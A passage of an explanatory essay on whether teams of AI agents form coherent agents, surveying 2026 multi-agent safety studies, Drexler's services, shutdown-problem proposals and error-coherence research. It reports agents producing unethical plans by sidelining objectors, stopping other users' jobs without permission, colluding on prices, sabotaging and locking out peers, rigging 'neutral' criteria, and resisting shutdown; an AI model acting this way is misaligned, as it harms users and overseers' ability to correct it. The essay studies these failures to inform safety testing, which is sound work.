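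So the welfare gap mostly reflects certainty. If a network sharpened agent 1's distribution by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them, the probability of a trial would rise from 90% to 99.3%, and agent 1 would gain 0.26 nats, more than 40 times its gain from joining agent 2. A positive gap may therefore show only that the output has become more predictable to the agent, whether or not the agent has any goal.

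A reviewer of Kulveit's essay proposes a stricter test, under which a decision shows intent only if it is the one best choice for some combination of beliefs and utilities. If two agents each toss a coin to choose heads or tails, each could intend to choose that way, for example to match or outguess the other. But the pair has no collective intent, because no utility function makes a random mixture of results strictly better than each of those results. By this standard, a network's output distribution isn't necessarily an agent's choice.

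The theory also applies to only one step at a time. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next pieces of text, and a preference for the next word does not amount to a plan. To find a goal by the causal test in the last section, an assessor would have to see how the distribution over outcomes changes with the circumstances.

### Coalitions and hierarchies

Kulveit wants a theory that describes a whole and its parts as the same type of object, represents their goals, and can express conflicts between levels. For example, a corporation might want its employees to be more loyal, or might gain agency at their expense. The whole doesn't have to be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but much less than its members.

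The theory of inner agents meets the first requirement, since a pool of distributions is also a distribution. Whether it represents goals depends on the definition of utility discussed above. The theory can represent some conflict, because a whole can gain while one of its parts loses. But its inner agents can't act strategically towards one another, for example by bargaining or misreporting.

Kulveit also hopes that such a theory could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He contrasts people who suppress some of their desires with people whose desires cooperate. Bringing out a persona in order to suppress it is an example of the first, and the welfare gap could at least measure the loss to the suppressed agent.

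In a comment on Kulveit's essay, Ngo explained that he prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a hierarchy can have three layers that do three different things, while coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions. In *The coalitional frame*, he describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves. He also cites the United States, which has balanced the rights of its states against the benefits of central power since it was founded. Ngo argues that bargains like these need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The logarithmic pool always maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, adjusted for entropy, so it excludes the kind of bargain that motivates Ngo's informal writing.

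### Finding the inner agents

No one can tell from a network's output which inner agents produced it. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of different inner agents, even if some are chosen in advance. The output in the first table could come from one agent that gives holding back a 90% probability and another that gives a trial 99.7%. Anyone who claims that a network contains a hostile agent can therefore always find other agents that make the claim fit the output.

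Requiring every agent to gain excludes that pair but doesn't leave a unique answer. The agents (0.8941, 0.0800, 0.0259) and (0.8941, 0.0259, 0.0800) produce the same output as the original two, and both gain.

Looking inside the network helps only if there is an independent reason to divide it in a particular way, because the softmax argument applies to every way of writing the scores as a sum. Choosing the parts still doesn't determine their weights. If one part triples the odds of a trial over holding back, it corresponds to an agent with odds of 9 to 1 at a weight of 0.5, or 81 to 1 at a weight of 0.25.

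In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) trained a single language model to carry out internally a debate that would otherwise need several agents. The internal debate used up to 93% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. By altering the model's internal activity, they found separate "agent subspaces" that they could control. The result shows that one network can hold distinguishable agents, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates them or that they combine by logarithmic pooling.

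Such a model would be good for testing the theory. Researchers could estimate each agent's distribution from some of the questions, strengthen one agent slightly, and measure the change in the output on other questions. If the agents pool logarithmically, the log-probabilities should shift in proportion to that agent's profile, and doubling the increase in weight should roughly double the shift. If the shifts don't follow this pattern, the logarithmic pool doesn't describe how those agents combine.

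## Checking whether aligned components make an aligned team

Developers usually train and test AI models one at a time. They call a model aligned if it behaves as they intend, for example by being honest and refusing to help with serious harm. If all three models on the release committee have passed such tests, the company might expect the committee to be safe too. In 2026, several research groups tested this assumption by comparing a single agent with a team on the same tasks.

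A team that does worse than a single agent may be pursuing a collective goal that none of its components has, as the actor-critic system does. It may also be that the important facts never reached the component that made the decision, or that no component had the job of acting on them. An assessor can check these more ordinary explanations by supplying the facts or assigning the job. If that stops the harm, a collective goal isn't needed to explain the harm.

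### Teams of consultants and programmers

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethical behaviour. Ten asked for a consulting proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had pursued the same aim through discriminatory loans, which led to a $335 million settlement.

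The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the false articles in its data got more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the lowest possible cost.

In the consulting teams, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another. The single agent received the same list of roles and an instruction to simulate their discussion. A language model then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and, separately, on how well it followed Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and measured either views and false articles or costs and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the program.

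Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. In consulting, the ethics gap was 2.92 points. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if they were carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings were 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents, while the language model's were 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was smaller in the human ratings, so the automatic scores may exaggerate it.

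A newer model closed most of the gap on two kinds of task and none of it on the third:

| Single agent's lead in ethics (scale of 0 to 1) | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, but neither model was a good test. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

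The transcripts suggest that splitting the task caused much of the problem. Agents with broad roles brought up ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

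Some agents did object or refuse to take part, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. The team was in effect using an aggregation rule that gives no weight to refusals. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a request 30% of the time. If one refusal were enough to stop the work, the team would refuse 83% of the time. If the others carry on without the objectors, the team refuses only when all five do, or 0.2% of the time.

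The team worked around anyone who stood in the way of a proposal. Of the study's findings, this looks most like a collective goal, but the same pattern would appear if each agent preferred to write to colleagues who sent back usable material. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing how the team works, which a follow-up study did.

### Duties that no one owns

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the sepsis and news tasks to five Claude models. In the sepsis task, the program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to meet the first target, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. Every program therefore had to exceed the cost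 limit or miss more sepsis cases than the target allowed.

Each team had a project manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not message one another. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that its gap on another will be small.

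The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. On average across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference was 18 points among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, 17 when they were also alike in whether anyone noticed the harm, and 4 when they were also alike in whether anyone tried to fix it.

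These three behaviours thus account for 84% of the gap, and the largest drop comes with the last one. This suggests that teams often saw the problem and left it alone. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. Changing the teams directly gives stronger evidence:

| Change to the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by the three behaviours |
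|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Have the manager write down the safety requirements first | 15.2 | 6% |
| Appoint a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Write the requirements and appoint a lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, whose job was to make sure the whole system was safe and who could change any file. The document worked differently, apparently by making each programmer more cautious. It hardly affected how often teams tested their program or found problems.

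Reviews by separate agents, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap either. Shen and colleagues had seen why reviews might fail, since their reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One agent approved a method that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

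For the sepsis task, a duty that no agent was responsible for is a better explanation than a collective goal of saving money. The safety lead was a copy of the same model with access to the same files, so the main change was in who had the job and the authority to do it. The news task is less clear, because the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, and teams of Opus 4.6 were still 8 points behind with both a document and a lead.

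The remedies also have drawbacks. Catching more cases of sepsis usually means treating more patients who don't have it, so a team that scores above the single agent may simply be more cautious. For the release committee, a safety lead would be one model that checks the whole version and can stop its release. The company would have to accept that this model will sometimes stop good software.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

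The teams so far shared a single task. When several people each send their own agent to use a common resource, their goals differ from the start. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, which covered a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results for teams whose agents could communicate:

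| Resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

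With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and larger teams had more idle agents. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Nobody had the job of deciding whose work mattered most. When the researchers added a lead and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

In the clinic, missing information explained only some of the failures. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient whose facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. For Sonnet 5 the figure was 47%, so lost information mattered more. Clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the teams' overall success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates were higher than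 the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not get the new instructions.

In the group orders, messages often arrived too late. Users' agents sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. For Opus 5, a plain rerun of failed cases succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 47% when only a lead could place the order and 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Appointing a lead therefore does little about unread messages, though it is a good remedy when no agent is responsible for a task.

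None of this looks like the pursuit of a collective goal. An observer who modelled the computing team as one agent maximising the total value of the work would predict far better results than the team achieved. A high total can also hide harm to individual users. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

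A coordinator isn't always an option, because users may not want to share their requests with it, and many such groups of agents form without anyone designing them.

### Copies that make the same choice

A group can also fail because its members are too alike. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that when 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue and had no way to coordinate all tried to get ahead by sending requests as fast as they could. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

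*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of shared information. Nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine choose the larger service, six jobs get done instead of eight. In one comparison, the researchers gave the agents in a group either the same number or different numbers. With two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups that shared a number had markedly different results. Giving agents different inputs generally reduced the waste.

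A shared warning can have the same effect. In *Warned alike*, a road-choice experiment, language-model agents that received the same forecast about other drivers avoided the less crowded road.

The people in the experiment took the less-crowded road, while the AI agents, given the same warning, avoided it. For groups with a high share of agents, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports average times of 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents.

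Similar training and similar information are enough to explain why such agents may look as if they are following a common plan. The lack of a plan doesn't make them safe. Suppose each of ten copies takes some harmful action in 1% of situations. All ten will almost never do it at once if they err independently, but they will do it together in 1% of situations if they all react to the same feature of the situation.

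In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI agents that misaligned behaviour can be highly correlated across copies of a model. When one copy misbehaves, others are likely to as well. Evidence that a model has no lasting harmful goal would not rule out this kind of failure, because the copies need only go wrong in the same situation.

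Anderson therefore recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one they use, ideally from another family. That may not be enough, because *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more strongly correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. As with votes, the release committee's developers have to measure the correlation.

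### Cooperation, collusion and conflict

Anthropic's report also covers agents working with or against one another. When agents built a game together, older models made many conflicting code changes that never became part of the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, so working together smoothly did not guarantee a good product.

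The best candidate for a collective goal comes from a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

Matching prices alone would prove little, since honest competitors with equal costs may also charge the same. An explicit agreement on minimum prices is stronger evidence, because a single seller maximising the group's total profit would also avoid a price war. An assessor could settle the matter with the causal test, by changing the wholesale cost or the customers' demand and checking whether prices move as that single seller's would. In this case, more communication and clearer roles could make the problem worse.

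In another experiment, three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They mistook one another's work for deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Most conflicts between agents based on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace.

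Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This let the group act as one, but the users had not agreed to it. In one run, the agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. An assessor who recorded only that the agents settled the dispute would miss both the users' lack of agreement and the Rust agent's search for favourable criteria.

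### What to measure before deployment

No arrangement of agents is known to be safe everywhere. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams and found that their structure had little effect on the ethics gap. But in tests of whether systems would carry out harmful requests, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found that the safest design in one setting was the riskiest in another. They advise testing each system in the setting where it will run. For the release committee, that means the following measurements:

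1. Compare the committee with a single agent that has the same model, documents and task. If the committee uses different models, test each of them alone. The cases should make safety costly, for example by planting a serious flaw in a version that is due the next day. Include a single agent that has been told it is responsible for safety, to check that a remedy does more than mention the subject.
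2. Run enough cases. If each run either passes or fails, 30 runs per arrangement give the difference a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points, and 200 runs reduce it to about 10. Report the worst runs as well as the average, and give separate results for each user or department.
3. Use the logs to find where failures begin. Record whether any model tested the whole version, noticed the flaw and tried to stop the release, and whether the component that made the decision had the important facts before it acted.
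4. Measure how often the models fail on the same cases, including any model that monitors the others. Then vary the order and wording of their information to see whether the shared failures depend on a shared input.
5. Supply missing facts, give one component the duty and authority to act on them, and run the cases again. If the committee still favours release, change the stakes, as in the causal test, and check whether a single goal predicts its decisions.
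6. Repeat the measurements after any change to the models, their roles or the links between them.

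## Deciding how coherent a composite should be

Tests can show that a composite contradicts itself, accepts a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, or works towards a goal that nobody gave it. Its designer can then make it more coherent. For the release committee, this would mean pooling the models' probabilities, writing down one set of utilities and letting a single component make every decision. Whether this makes the committee safer depends on whether the utilities are right and whether anyone could correct them if they were wrong.

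### What coherence offers and what it risks

An incoherent committee loses money to anyone who uses a Dutch book or money pump against it, and it can waste effort even when no one is exploiting it. For example, if it votes for a full release on Monday and a trial on Tuesday, the engineers start preparing for both and finish neither.

Coherence also makes a system easier to predict and inspect. If one utility function governs the committee's decisions, a manager can see that a flawed release is scored at −30 and argue that the score should be closer to −90. If three models just vote yes or no, the manager has no such number to correct.

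The drawback is that coherence helps a system pursue any goal, good or bad. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a rule of thumb from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. To use made-up numbers, if a system with a total capability of 100 raises that fraction from 30% to 90%, its effective capability triples from 30 to 90. Incoherence is also poor protection, because a system with a total capability of 400 that applies only 30% of it coherently still has an effective capability of 120, more than the coherent system's 90.

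A coherent system may also resist correction, since it can't finish its work if someone switches it off. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that an agent would tend to avoid shutdown under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that a result about most ways of rearranging an agent's values is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. This is a fair objection to the general argument, but there is also some direct evidence. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish which found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier models to resist shutdown.

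### Drexler's services

One way to limit these risks is to avoid building a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Together the services can do anything a general AI could, including developing new services.

Drexler argues against the common assumption that a system of rational agents must itself act as one utility maximiser. He grants that a good service may maximise expected utility, but points out that this can be trivially true. A program that maps each text to a translation can't make inconsistent choices, however much it knows about the world, and neither can a system that acts only once. A service can therefore be highly intelligent without having goals that extend beyond the end of its task.

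Combining such services doesn't automatically create a broader goal either. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and rational agents can reach outcomes that all of them would prefer to change. A designer can also set services against one another, with one proposing plans and another criticising them. A client can consult either of two competing services, but modelling them as one agent leaves out that option. Drexler adds that designers can avoid collusion, because a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt its answers to suit a partner.

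This shows that a collection of services need not become an agent, but it doesn't rule out that one will. Drexler concedes that people could build an agent out of services and that harmful agents might emerge without anyone intending it.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo gave reasons to expect separate AI services to combine into one system. Suppose one AI proposes a company's strategy, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. Competition then gives the company a reason to remove the executive, which leaves a single system that decides and acts, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

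Ngo also gives technical reasons to doubt that the services would stay separate. Many tasks don't divide neatly, and merging services that need similar skills would be more efficient. Some component also has to combine the services for each new task. To do this well, it needs a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, and if it has a goal of its own, it can use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo sees a trade-off because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

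Contracts could have a similar effect, as they did for the pair who shared a pizza. Training could too, as in the actor-critic method.

### What designers have built since

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. The systems of 2025 and 2026 often consist of many components, but these are usually general-purpose agents that plan, act and adjust to what they observe, so Drexler's argument about fixed functions doesn't cover them. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game negotiated minimum prices within three rounds. Many teams of agents also have a coordinator, the component that worried Ngo.

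In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general individually. In their example, one agent writes a financial report after having a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. None of the four could have produced the report alone. They expect this to happen because frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies will prefer cheaper specialists. When they wrote, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Single models have since become far more capable, which weakens the argument that one agent would lack the necessary skills, but not the argument about cost.

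Such a patchwork might go unnoticed, since nobody would launch it as a product. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve and no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These signs show what the agents can do together, but not whether they form a group agent, like a firm, or merely trade with one another, as in a market. We would still need something like the causal test to find out whether one goal predicts what the network does.

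A network can also do harm without a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mention agents that combine individually harmless abilities to carry out a cyberattack. They cite Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) on the risk of simple agents forming an unintended "super-agent", while Tomašev and colleagues cite the same work on collusion and failures to coordinate. Too little unity leads to coordination failures, but too much can produce collusion or a super-agent, so a designer has to know which danger is greater before connecting the agents more closely. In most of the 2026 team experiments, the agents had too little unity.

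### Leaving a gap around shutdown

A designer might also build a capable, unified system whose preferences are deliberately incomplete in one place. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley sets out to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Complete preferences make the second requirement hard to meet. An agent that gives utility 8 to working for another month and 7 to shutting down today has a reason to block the shutdown button, and if the numbers were reversed, it would have a reason to press it. It has neither reason only when the two utilities are exactly equal, and any small change in its prospects breaks the tie.

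Thornley's proof of this assumes more than completeness. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive and not depend on which other options are available, and the agent must plan by reasoning backwards from its later choices. It must also care only about results, not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that under these conditions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent its shutdown.

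Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between two ways of spending a month, but none between working for a month and working for a day. Suppose blocking the shutdown button costs $5. If the agent compares plans separately for each length of working time, blocking makes the result $5 worse at every length. The extra working time doesn't count as a gain, so the agent leaves the button alone.

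*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents with a reward that falls when they keep choosing rounds of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays four rounds, each worth 1 point, halved for every earlier round of the same length. Four long rounds earn 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 points, while two long and two short rounds earn 3. An agent that can't remember earlier rounds does best by choosing each length half the time. It still earns more by doing its task well, whatever length it chooses.

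*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives another argument for such gaps, based on a game in which an AI can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or shut itself down.

Critics object that the gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. The contract argument implies that the agent has a reason to fill them. Even if *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is right to deny this, an agent that can't rank its plans still has to pick one. It might pick a plan that includes blocking the shutdown button and then stick to it. Its preferences would then have become complete in practice, which commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* call "trammelling".

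The $5 argument is a partial answer, because a plan that pays to block the button is worse at every length than one that doesn't. But the argument fails if blocking is free or is a side effect of useful work, for example if moving to a faster server also disconnects the button. An assessor should therefore offer the agent free ways to block the button, at the start and in the middle of a long task.

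The aggregation rule determines whether a composite keeps the gap in preferences. Suppose a veto committee leaves the button alone by default and changes its plan only if every component supports the change. One component with no preference about length is then enough to stop the committee from blocking the button. But if a coordinator combines the components' reports into a single score for each plan, the composite loses the gap, even if every component had it.

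### Systematic and erratic failures

How much a designer should worry about a coherent wrong goal depends partly on how capable models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern. Dutch books and money pumps test a different kind of coherence.

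The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 answers to each. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both groups were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share from variance stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise.

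Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

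Critics questioned both the measure and the conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure the size of the error. Nearly all the error of an almost perfect model could come from variance, which would be no reason to trust its goals. Discussing that critique, the researchers admitted that parts of their blog post were sloppy and that "coherence" was a confusing name, but they maintained that the measure's link with task length was extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link may come from the questions, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

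The measure also compares separate runs, so it can't show whether a model is consistent within one run. A system that adopted a different wrong goal each time it started, and then pursued that goal competently for a week, would count as erratic. Hägele and colleagues expect systematic error to dominate in capable models if training rewards the wrong thing. Their results are a good reason to check long tasks while they are running, but only weak evidence against coherent wrong goals, especially since the models tested date from 2025.

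The study also tested the effect of combining several samples. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science benchmark and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduced the total error, and bias made up a larger share of the error that remained.

That can make decisions worse. Suppose some software has a serious flaw, and the company applies its usual 25% limit. A model gives one of two estimates, each half the time:

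| Model's estimates | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance | Bad releases, one run | Bad releases, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 39% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2% | 50% | 87.5% |

In the second row, the model's average estimate of 0.2 is on the wrong side of the limit, so averaging makes the bad decision more consistent. Before combining runs, the company should use past cases to check which side of the limit the average falls on. It should also average the estimates before it acts, because it can't average the releases themselves. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when actions are irreversible.

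### Who answers for a composite

Even a well-tested composite will sometimes do harm, and it may be unclear who is to blame. List discusses "responsibility gaps", in which a system causes harm that a person would have been responsible for had they done the same thing, but nobody is fully responsible. For example, in 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm.

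People can be responsible for an AI system's actions because they operate it, authorise it or design it. For the release committee, these people might be the employee who runs it, the manager who approved it and the engineers who chose its aggregation rule. Even if all of them were careful, the committee could still release something harmful.

List therefore thinks that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility themselves, as companies can. Such a system would need to make moral judgments about its options and act on them, and to have the relevant information and control over its choice. People could then ask for its reasons and challenge them. A committee caught in the discursive dilemma can't give such reasons. This accountability requires consistent judgments, but it doesn't require the system to pursue one overall goal.

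For systems that can't yet meet these conditions, List proposes that regulators allow high-stakes uses only if legal representatives take on full responsibility, backed if necessary by assets or insurance. Another option is strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. This is useful for composites because no court has to decide whether the composite is an agent or which component failed. List also discusses a proposal for an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In a composite, it would have to record each component's reports as well as the final decision.

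Whether anyone can impose such rules on every component depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian industry department, but the report doesn't commit the government to any action.

| Governance | Example | Who can impose controls |
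|---|---|---|
| Singular | a company's internal system for processing claims | the company |
| Federated | a marketplace where several organisations' agents follow agreed rules | the organisations together, through those rules |
| Open | agents that deal with strangers on the internet | no single body, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action |

The company alone governs the release committee, so it can change the voting rule or appoint a safety lead whenever it likes. If it gives a supplier's agent a vote, it loses that freedom. Before doing so, it should agree with the supplier on logs, spending limits and liability.

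### Matching coherence to the case

A designer can choose a different degree of coherence for each part of a system.

Probabilities should be coherent wherever bets, prices or decisions follow from them. Making them coherent takes little computation and doesn't give the system a new goal. The designer should still keep the original estimates so that someone can investigate wide disagreements.

Each shared constraint needs a named owner, such as the program that enforces a budget or the safety lead who can stop a release. Components with different goals can then work together, because the owner controls only that constraint. When several organisations are involved, their agreement has to name the owner.

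Designers should unify goals only where people can inspect and change them. The release committee qualifies because it serves one company, makes one kind of decision and follows utilities that a manager can read. The company can also test it by changing the stakes, and people outside the committee can overrule it. A network that serves many users, hires other agents and runs for months doesn't qualify. Drexler's bounded tasks and independent critics suit it better, even if they make it slower. A gap around shutdown could add some protection in either case, but nobody should rely on it until it has worked in tests on long tasks.

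Competition will make separate components look expensive, as Ngo predicted. If a company merges them to save money, it should treat the result as a new system and test it for exploitable preferences and unintended goals before giving it the old system's permissions.
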